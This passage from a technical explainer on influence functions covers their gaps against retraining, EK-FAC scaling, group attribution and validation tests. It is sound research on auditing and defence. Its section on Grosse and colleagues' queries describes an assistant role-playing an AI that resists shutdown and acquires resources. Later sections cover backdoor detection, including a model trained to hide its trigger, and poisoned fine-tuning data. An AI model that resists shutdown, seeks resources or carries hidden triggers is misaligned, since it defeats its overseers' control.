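The warm-start gap can hide the example an auditor is looking for. In the earlier network f(x) = ux₁ + vx₂, for instance, x₂ might be 1 in a single training example and 0 in all others. Training starts at v = 0 and reaches v = 5 by fitting that example. Retraining from scratch without it leaves v at 0, but continuing from the trained weights without it leaves v at 5, because the loss on the remaining examples doesn't depend on v. The influence score is zero because the network fits the example perfectly, which makes the example's gradient zero.

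The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before the network converges. Suppose training of the two-weight network stops when the output is 0.8. Continuing without the target of 2 raises the output to 0.889, although removing a high target ought to lower it. The output rises because of the extra training, which would have raised it to 1 with all ten targets. The difference between the two runs is again −0.111. The influence estimate at the early stopping point, using the Gauss-Newton matrix, is −0.12, close to that difference.

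The table shows some of the gaps that Bae and colleagues measured. Each gap is the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. The scale depends on the type of output, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
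| Three-layer network, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights has a strictly convex loss, and all five gaps vanish. In the neural networks, the gaps in the first three columns are the largest. The transformer, the only language model in the study, also has clearly visible linearisation and solver errors.

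Stronger damping reduced the solver error by making the matrix easier to invert accurately, and it reduced the linearisation error by keeping the weights close to where they started. But it widened the proximity gap. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall mismatch.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The model at the fourth stage of the chain, just before linearisation, minimises an objective that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman objective. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the resulting set of weights, as a function of ε:

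PBRF(ε) = the w that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(w, xᵢ), f(w\*, xᵢ)) − εℓ(w) + ½λ‖w − w\*‖².

Here w\* stands for the trained weights, whether or not training finished, and λ is the damping constant. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output y on example i is from the old output y\*. With L for the loss as a function of the output, it is

D(y, y\*) = L(y) − L(y\*) − L′(y\*)(y − y\*).

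For squared error, this divergence is ½(y − y\*)². For both squared error and cross-entropy, minimising the sum of these divergences trains the network to reproduce its own old predictions. The PBRF therefore makes the model worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their current values.

Applying the implicit function theorem to this objective gives the damped Gauss-Newton influence formula:

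1. At ε = 0, every divergence and the penalty on movement are zero at w\* and positive or zero elsewhere. The trained weights are therefore a minimum of this objective, even if training stopped early.
2. Differentiating D twice with respect to the weights gives L″∇f∇fᵀ + (L′(y) − L′(y\*))∇²f. At w\* the outputs y and y\* are equal, so the second piece is exactly zero.
3. The Hessian of the whole objective at w\* is therefore G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and I the identity. Damping makes it invertible.
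4. The theorem gives a first-order change of (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ for the removal of one example.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) explain the second step for non-linear networks. The Gauss-Newton matrix only approximates the Hessian of the training loss, but it is the exact Hessian of the divergence term. The original derivation had to assume that the gradient is zero and the matrix is invertible, but here both are true by construction. It remains to check whether the step is short enough for the first-order formula to be accurate.

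In the two-weight network with damping of 2, solving the full PBRF objective changes the output by −0.052, and retraining changes it by −0.111. The damped influence estimate is −0.05, so it approximates the PBRF well but retraining poorly.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in five networks trained on handwritten digits. They compared the changes in test loss predicted by influence estimates with the actual changes. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for continued training, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. Users of influence functions usually want a ranking, and rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 to 0.99.

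### Whether an answer to a different question is good enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and are not fragile as earlier critics had argued. Their case is good on unfinished training, because nobody who asks what an example taught a model wants the answer mixed with the effect of training for longer. In four small networks, the correlation between influence estimates and the results of ordinary continued training was between 0.05 and 0.44. It rose to between 0.52 and 0.92 when the researchers subtracted the results of a second continuation that kept the example, as in the calculation with the output of 0.8.

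Some uses of influence scores don't require a prediction about retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10 per cent of a set of digit images, then ranked the images by how much removing each one would affect its own loss. Inspecting the top 20 per cent of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did much better than random inspection. A person can check each label by eye, so a bad score wastes some time but does not lead to a false conclusion.

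An auditor who wants to know which data taught a model a dangerous behaviour usually wants to answer the original question of what the model would have become without that data. The auditor may want to delete the data and retrain, or to assign responsibility to whoever supplied it. The PBRF cannot answer that question, because it starts from a model that has already learned from the example and holds its other predictions in place. For the rare input x₂, its result is the opposite of the answer to the original question. The auditor therefore cannot dismiss the warm-start gap, which was the largest or close to the largest in most of these networks, as a nuisance like unfinished training.

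Schioppa and colleagues give another reason for doubt. When two training runs start from the same parameters but one gives an example slightly less weight, each small difference changes all the later gradients. They prove an upper bound on the distance between the runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Negative curvature can cause such growth. The most negative Hessian eigenvalue in their image classifier was about −5. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent would multiply a difference along the corresponding eigenvector by 1.05 at each step, or by about 130 after 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

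Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, and that their accuracy fades as training continues. They therefore used influence functions to correct individual wrong predictions, by taking a few training steps on the influential examples. This is a narrower use than explaining where a behaviour came from, but the user can see immediately whether the correction worked.

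So a close match with the PBRF is evidence that the software did the calculation correctly. Testing whether the result also predicts the effect of deleting training data requires retraining the model.

### Scaling to 52 billion weights with EK-FAC

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than about 300 million weights. One obstacle was computing the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient. LiSSA approximates this product in up to thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must repeat them for every new query.

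Grosse and colleagues instead fit EK-FAC once for each model. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, the software rotates the gradient into EK-FAC's eigenvectors, divides each entry by the curvature in that direction plus a damping constant, and rotates the result back. The damping constant was one tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated the other weights as fixed. For the 52-billion-weight model, they also split each of K-FAC's small matrices into two blocks to save memory.

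The training gradients were then the main expense. The software multiplies the inverse matrix by the query's gradient once, and then takes a dot product with the gradient of each candidate passage. Computing those gradients for the whole training corpus would have cost as much as training the model, and naively the bill would have come due again for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this:

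- They ranked passages by the words they shared with the query and computed gradients only for the top 10,000. This is cheap, but it favours passages with overlapping words and so hides more abstract connections.
- They stored compressed gradients for many queries at once and compared each training gradient with all of them. This let them search at least 10 million passages without filtering, still only a fraction of the corpus.

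"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" validated its scores against the PBRF, not against retraining. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than plain dot products between gradients did. The test did not include the largest model.

### What the shutdown and role-play queries support

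Besides the reply about shutdown, Grosse and colleagues studied two others in which an early assistant played a misaligned AI. In one, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and to defend the factory against attempts to stop production. In the other, it said its goals were to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages for both replies were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. For the smallest model, one influential passage for the paperclip reply was just the word "paper" repeated over and over.

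They found no near-copies of the replies in the training data and concluded that the model was imitating, at an abstract level, how texts portray such machines. They called this weak evidence against the alternative, that the replies came from sophisticated planning. The evidence is weak because, if the model had learned to plan from a great many examples, each with a small influence, none of those examples would have reached the top of the list.

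These conclusions depend on retraining to different degrees. The contrast between small and large models does not depend on it, because that contrast is about which training gradients line up with the query's gradient in each trained model. The finding that there were no near-copies comes from a search of the text, so its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

The claim that the behaviour results from imitating certain passages needs evidence from retraining. It implies that a model trained without such passages would have been less likely to give these replies, and Grosse and colleagues did not test that. They warn that their method probably misses changes that require several layers to develop together. A developer who filtered articles about AI risk out of the training data because of these rankings would be relying on the same untested claim.

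Grosse and colleagues' finding about word order calls for similar caution. They made up a sentence about the first president of an invented republic and measured the influence of various rewordings. Rewordings that gave the office before the name had high influence. When the name came first, the influence was no greater than that of the name alone. This result describes how the finished model would respond to a small update, and they note that full training might still teach the connection in both directions.

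Two further choices affect how far the rankings apply to a deployed assistant. The replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores describe smaller models before fine-tuning. The scores can suggest how the assistant became able to give such a reply, but not why it gave that one. Grosse and colleagues also omitted passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens from most of their displayed results, because these passages often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such passages reflected errors in the method or real influence.

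The scores were small. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. A leading passage for the reply about becoming superintelligent scored 0.088, an increase of about 9 per cent. Removing a behaviour by deleting data would therefore probably require deleting many passages.

### Groups of examples

A group's influence score is usually the sum of its members' scores. Suppose the ten targets of the two-weight network are five 2s and five 0s. Each 2 has an influence score of −0.10 on the output, so the score for all five is −0.50. But retraining on only the five 0s brings the output to 0, a change of −1. Adding up the true effects of removing each 2 separately still gives only −0.56, because each of those retraining runs includes the other four 2s.

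*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that the additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. It adds a second-order term for q, the quantity of interest. If uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ for each removed example and H_q is the Hessian of q, the extra term is

(1/2N²) Σᵢⱼ uᵢᵀH_q uⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs in the group. A pair contributes a positive amount if both examples push the model in directions that change q in similar ways, as near-duplicates do. In the paper's experiments, this correction tracked the removal of whole groups substantially better than the plain sum.

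The correction still uses the first-order estimate of how far the weights move. Suppose we remove two of the 2s and measure the loss on a test example whose target is also 2. The plain sum predicts an increase of 0.20 and the correction raises this to 0.21, but the actual increase is 0.28.

Choi and colleagues instead correct the predicted change in the weights. They sort the removed examples into clusters with similar gradients and keep the direction of change that the usual formula predicts for each cluster. They then subtract the curvature that the removed examples contributed and recalculate how far to move in each direction. When the same two 2s are removed, the curvature across the valley falls from 2 to 1.6, and the predicted change in output goes from −0.20 to −0.25, which matches the result of retraining.

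Choi and colleagues tested this on random groups of training examples, with the PBRF as the standard. They report R², which is 1 when the predicted sizes are exactly right. A version with a single cluster, which can only rescale the plain sum, predicted the sizes better than the plain sum did. Adding a second cluster raised R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30 per cent of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image classifier with 1 per cent removed. The plain sum ranked the groups well despite large errors in size, as earlier work they cite from 2019 had also found.

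Scores within a group can also cancel when summed. Removing one 2 and one 0 from the ten targets gives scores of −0.10 and +0.10, which sum to zero. A total near zero can therefore mean either that no example in the group matters or that several matter in opposite directions. Choi and colleagues found that the plain sum tended to have larger errors when the individual scores in a group varied more. The spread of the scores is therefore a useful warning sign, and it takes almost no computation.

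An auditor would normally delete the passages with the highest scores rather than a random group. These passages tend to resemble one another, so their effects are likely to overlap more than those of random examples. Larger deletions also make the underlying mismatch worse. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the training data, and that the warm-start gap grew too. The new group methods reduce the first of these problems but not the second.

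Duplicates show why that matters. If the network learns v = 5 from two training examples with x₂ = 1, instead of one, removing just one and retraining still gives v = 5, but removing both and retraining from scratch leaves v at 0. Each example's true effect is therefore zero on its own, although together they account for everything the network learned about x₂. Because the network fits both examples perfectly, their influence scores are also zero, as are the plain sum and both corrections.

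## Checking influence scores against retraining

An auditor can check influence scores by training at least one more model. Usually, the auditor removes a single example or random halves of the data, or uses data whose effect is already known.

### Retraining tests and the linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out retraining removes one example, trains again and compares the change with the influence score. Two runs on identical data end differently because their starting weights and batch order differ, and removing one example among thousands usually has a smaller effect than this random variation. Suppose removing an example raises the loss on a test question by 0.001, while that loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Giving each pair of runs the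 same starting weights and batch order helps only while the two runs stay close together, and small differences can grow quickly during training.

Removing half the data produces larger effects. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the standard measure of this kind, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, compute it as follows:

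1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data.
2. Retrain on each subset with several random seeds, and average the quantity of interest, such as the model's score for the correct answer to one test question.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it, with positive scores for examples that raise the quantity.
4. Rank the subsets by these sums and by the retrained results, and compute the rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated.
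5. Average the correlation over many test questions.

Suppose the two-weight network has four training examples at x = 1, with targets 3, 1, 0 and 0. After training, the network outputs their mean, 1, and the influence formula gives the examples scores of 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25. The table shows four subsets of two examples each. One column deliberately uses a wrong score for the example with target 1, −0.3 instead of 0.

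| Targets kept | Sum of scores | Sum with the error | Change in output after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The correct scores rank the subsets correctly, so the LDS is 1, even though each sum is half the true change. The error swaps the top two subsets with each other and the bottom two with each other, which lowers the LDS to 0.6.

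A high LDS therefore shows that the scores rank random subsets well, but not that deleting the top-ranked examples would remove a behaviour. If a passage appears ten times in the training data, a random half keeps at least one copy 99.9 per cent of the time, so the test almost never measures what happens when all the copies are gone. The test also takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for one experiment.

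Planting data takes less compute. The auditor adds examples with a known effect, or removes known examples, and trains a second model to confirm that the behaviour changes. The scores pass if those examples rank near the top. The result is clear for behaviours like the planted one, but planted examples often resemble the test question, so a simple text search may find them too. The test therefore needs such a search as a baseline.

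### Fragile scores and noisy tests

The best-known negative result is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), by Basu, Pope and Feizi. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, influence estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining and were sensitive to the network's depth, its regularisation and the choice of test point. Other researchers have since attributed part of the disagreement to the retraining comparison itself. Epifano and colleagues (2023) traced some of it to the design of the evaluation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in initialisation and training.

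Random variation is only part of the explanation, though. Hong and colleagues retrained about 5,000 tiny networks for each setting (50 seeds for each of 100 subsets), which averaged out most of the noise. The LDS still fell as the networks got deeper, with every curvature matrix they tested.

### Finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on harmless instructions mixed with 20 harmful requests and compliant answers. After fine-tuning on harmless data alone, Llama 2 complied with 0.48 per cent of other harmful requests. Adding the 20 examples raised this to about 90 per cent, so they caused the increase, at least as a group.

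For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the harmful ones. They tested three gradient methods: LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and plain dot products between gradients, which ignore curvature. They compared these with representation similarity, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them match its activations on the test case. In other tests, the correct examples were those from the same category as the test case, or those with the same planted trigger phrase. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked examples that were correct, using the best of the three gradient methods for each test.

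| Test | Llama 2, gradients | Llama 2, similarity | Mistral, gradients | Mistral, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions, 5 categories | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Grammar tasks, 10 categories | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
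| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

When 8 per cent of the data was harmful, the gradient methods did no better on Llama 2 than a random choice, which would have been right 8 per cent of the time. Ranking by similarity nearly always put a harmful example first, but only 51 per cent of the harmful examples were near the top for Llama 2, and 16 per cent for Mistral. Someone using this ranking to clean the data would have left many harmful examples in place.

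Li and colleagues blame errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, most fundamentally, the definition of influence, because a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. The Hessian errors may have mattered a great deal, because in most tests LiSSA's results were almost identical to those of plain dot products. According to Wang and colleagues, common implementations of LiSSA start from the uncorrected gradient and may need thousands of steps, so the solver may have barely moved from that starting point. The experiment, which didn't include EK-FAC, is therefore strong evidence against these low-compute approximations in fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against influence functions with accurate curvature.

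The tests also favour similarity, because harmful requests resemble one another, as do arithmetic problems of the same kind. For the category tests, Li and colleagues assumed that examples from the same category matter most.

### Controlled tests on pretraining data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each one, they trained a second model on the same text, filtered to remove a target property, which was either a grammatical phenomenon or a fact. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked whether the training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

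Filtering removed the grammatical knowledge fairly well. With the largest training set, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86 per cent to 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Facts were harder to isolate. The Wikipedia-trained model got 20.5 per cent of 3,221 facts supported by its training text right, and removing the sentences about them lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points.

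Sindlinger and colleagues compared plain gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. In the largest models, the share of the top ten sentences with the target property depended heavily on the property:

| Property | Best result, share of top ten |
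|---|---|
| "There is" sentences with quantifiers | 86% |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexives perfectly because the word itself identifies them. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. For reflexives and words that need a negation, influence on the correct sentence was not enough without subtracting influence on a matching incorrect version. An auditor investigating an unexpected answer may not have such a version.

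Most of the top-ranked sentences without the target property were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the link was often looser. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments ranked highly because the team had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short sentence more weight.

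These are small models trained with a single seed, but facts have also been hard to trace in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the top 500 by influence in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

A highly ranked sentence that lacks the target property isn't necessarily a ranking error, and only retraining can show whether it affected the model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five language models with about 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence with EK-FAC. They set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 with the highest scores from the rest, and retrained with the same starting weights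 and data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing one phenomenon's sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 on the others. Dai and colleagues used separate test sentences for scoring and for measuring the drop, so the effect extended beyond the test sentences used for scoring. The largest drops were mostly on phenomena that the models had barely learned, so the top of the range is less informative than the median.

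Removing sentences chosen by keyword search did less damage. Together with Li and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that similarity search is good at finding examples that look like the test case, while influence scores can also find examples that look different but still matter. An auditor can use the same design by deleting the top-ranked data, retraining, and comparing the result with what happens after removing random data or similar-looking data. A successful test on 60,000 sentences doesn't validate the score of any individual sentence.

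### Whether better curvature gives better attributions

Hong and colleagues' evidence that better matrices give better scores came from tiny networks. Wang and colleagues tested larger networks by improving the way software solves for the inverse. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with products of the actual Gauss-Newton matrix. If G is that matrix, P is EK-FAC's version of it, λ is the damping and v is the gradient to multiply by the inverse, one correction changes the current answer x to

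x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − v].

The bracket measures how far x is from solving the equation, and α is a step size.

In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, let v be (1, 1) and the damping 0.1. Both entries of the correct answer are 0.476. Splitting the matrix by layer gives 0.909, nearly twice as much. One correction with α = ½ brings this to 0.496, and a second brings it to 0.477.

In real networks, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It improved the LDS in almost every setting. The settings included image classifiers, two regression problems and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several independently trained models often raised it to 0.6. The gain was largest for a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions. The LDS for this classifier rose from 0.25 with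 EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging.

Much of the benefit came from directions of low curvature. In two small image classifiers, Wang and colleagues projected the answers onto directions above various curvature thresholds, and removing the low-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS. This also explains why stopping an iterative solver early is harmful. Stopping LiSSA's basic iteration after J steps of size α has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With 100 steps of size 0.1, that extra damping is 0.1. In a direction with curvature 0.001 and intended damping of 0.0001, the inverse should be about 909, but the unfinished solver gives about 10.

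Even accurate curvature at the trained weights doesn't account for how removing an example changes the curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, recompute the Hessian without the example before inverting it. For simple models such as logistic regression, this only requires dividing the usual estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in the directions it affects. In the two-weight network with ten examples, each example has a leverage of 0.1, so the estimate changes from −0.10 to −0.111, matching the earlier correction. For an example with a leverage of 0.9, the corrected score is ten times the original.

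Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples. The rescaled scores closely matched retraining, while ordinary scores usually underestimated the effect. The two scores agreed when there were many more examples than weights or when regularisation was strong. In another test, they added one wrongly labelled image to the training data, as an attacker might, and predicted the effect of removing it. The rescaled score was much more accurate, so a search based on ordinary scores could overlook such an image. Rescaled scores still miss interactions between examples, because a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. When two targets of 2 are removed, the rescaled estimate is −0.222 and the true change is −0.25.

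Better curvature approximations help, though not every refinement does. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear gain from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction over K-FAC. An LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 also leaves much unexplained, even when the software solves the equation accurately, and logistic regression is an easier case than a neural network because its loss is convex.

### Bayesian influence functions

A degenerate minimum has no inverse Hessian, so Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They consider many sets of weights near the trained ones and ask how the average of a quantity q, such as the loss on a test question, changes when one training example counts for more:

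1. Define a probability distribution over weights w near the trained weights w\*, proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ ℓⱼ(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²),

where the sum covers the losses of all training examples and γ controls how strongly the distribution is tied to w\*.

2. Multiply the loss of example i by a factor β, which is 1 in the original distribution.
3. Differentiate the average of q with respect to β at β = 1. The exponential contributes −ℓᵢ and the normalising constant contributes the average of ℓᵢ, which leaves

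influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), q(w)).

If the example's loss and the test loss rise and fall together across nearby weights, the covariance is positive, and upweighting the example lowers the test loss. When a Gaussian describes the distribution well, the leading term of this formula is the ordinary damped influence function with γ as the damping constant. The covariance also includes higher-order effects, and it is well defined even if training did not reach a minimum.

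Those higher-order effects can reveal an example that ordinary influence functions miss. In the network f(x) = ux₁ + vx₂, training on the single example with x₂ = 1 set v to 5, but that example has an ordinary influence of zero. Suppose the other examples determine u, γ is 1, and the test input has the same rare feature and the same target. Both losses are then ½(v − 5)², their covariance is 0.125, and the Bayesian influence is −0.125. The sign is correct, because removing the example would raise the test loss. But retraining from scratch without the example would leave v at 0 and raise the test loss by 12.5, which is 100 times the size of the Bayesian influence. The Bayesian influence is so much smaller because it is computed from samples near the trained weights, which never reach v = 0.

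Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which requires no curvature matrix. The software repeatedly takes a small gradient step, pulls the weights slightly back towards w\*, adds random noise and records the loss on every example of interest.

Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC on an image classifier with about 2 million weights, retraining it on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeating the experiment with five seeds. The two methods performed about equally well. The Bayesian method was slightly ahead on smaller sets of images and slightly behind on larger ones, and both beat gradient similarity. However, their version of the LDS is an easier test than Wang and colleagues' version, which fixes the test question and correlates predicted and actual losses across subsets. Kreer and colleagues correlate them across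 test images for each subset, so a method could do fairly well just by recognising which images are always difficult. The scores also varied substantially from seed to seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, on each of 100 random halves of a Wikipedia sample. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for plain gradient similarity and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over settings.

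Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor result to sampling. The usual guarantees that Langevin dynamics converges to the intended distribution may not hold near degenerate minima. In a flat direction, only the pull of strength γ limits how far the weights move, and a weak pull takes many steps to have its full effect. With step size ε, the basic update needs about 2/(εγ) steps for this. In the speed test on larger Pythia models, where γ was 300 and ε was 0.000005, that comes to about 1,300 steps, but each run had only 500. (They also use a version that rescales the steps, which would change this figure.) The method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest of these models, but retraining them would have taken too much compute, so there is no LDS to show whether the scores were accurate.

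A stronger pull solves this problem but keeps the samples closer to the trained weights. There is no established way to choose γ, and its value affects which quantity the method estimates, as the damping constant does for ordinary influence functions.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another family of methods follows an example's effect through the training run instead of starting from the finished weights. If an example contributes slightly less at step t, the weights after that step shift by a small multiple of its gradient. Each later step then multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian at that step. Adding up the shifts from all T steps gives an estimated effect of removal of

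(η/N) Σₜ (I − ηH_T) … (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(wₜ).

If the Hessian and the example's gradient stay constant and all curvatures are positive, this sum approaches the ordinary influence function, (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ, as training gets longer. Unlike the ordinary influence function, the sum doesn't assume that training has converged, and it includes the example's effects from early in training.

Storing every step of a large training run is impractical. SOURCE, which Wang and colleagues tested, divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It must then compute something close to an inverse-Hessian product for each segment, so ASTRA's corrections apply here too, and they raised the LDS in most settings. SOURCE is designed for models that have not finished training. One test used a clothing-image classifier trained for only three passes through data in which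 30 per cent of the labels were random.

These methods still calculate a derivative, which describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, not of removing the example completely. For the rare feature x₂, suppose each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between v and 5. Removing the example would leave v at 0. After ten steps with the example, v is 3.26, and the derivative predicts that removing it would lower v by 1.94, which is in the right direction but too small. After 100 steps, v is almost exactly 5, but the derivative predicts a change of only about 0.0015, because training with slightly less weight on the example would have brought v to nearly the same value by then.

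An auditor also needs checkpoints saved during training, which outsiders rarely have. Although SOURCE and a related method, MAGIC, may agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because they don't scale well to many test questions.

### Flagging anomalous inputs and contaminated prompts

Some safety uses of influence scores don't require predicting the effect of retraining. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use Bayesian influence to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. Their method needs the trained model and a small set of trusted inputs, but not the training data. It samples nearby weights and records the losses on the trusted inputs and on the new input, using the model's own answer as the new input's label. It flags the new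 input if its loss doesn't vary together with the losses on the trusted inputs.

The argument for this is that a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact must depend mainly on weights that barely affect the loss on trusted inputs. The gradient of a triggered input then lies mostly in directions where the trusted loss is flat, while the gradients of normal inputs lie mostly in directions where it is curved. As a result, the losses on triggered and normal inputs vary almost independently.

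On 25 combinations of image datasets and attacks, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the best of the versions that check inputs one at a time scored 0.93 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. The next-best existing defence scored 0.83. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score. A user who doesn't know the attack could not do this.

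The results for language models are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a normal one. One Gemma model with 2 billion weights had learned to respond with hostility whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this model, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors that use internal activations. On a model trained to hide its trigger from such detectors, the method scored 1.00 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.91. That training targeted activations, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker who trains the model to defeat the loss correlations instead.

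Legitimate answers about rare subjects may also depend on flat directions, so they could cause false alarms. The method is slower than reading activations, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues recommend it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that lead a coding model to write insecure programs. The method multiplies the gradient of each generated program by a simplified K-FAC inverse and measures the length of the result, which estimates how far the weights would have to move to accommodate that program. A statistical test then compares a batch of incoming prompts with a harmless reference set. On three models with 3 to 7 billion weights, the AUROC reached 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the batch was malicious, and the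 method clearly outperformed programs that scan code for known weaknesses. The test classifies the batch as a whole, so someone still has to find the malicious prompts in it.

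## Predicting whether fine-tuning will preserve safety behaviour

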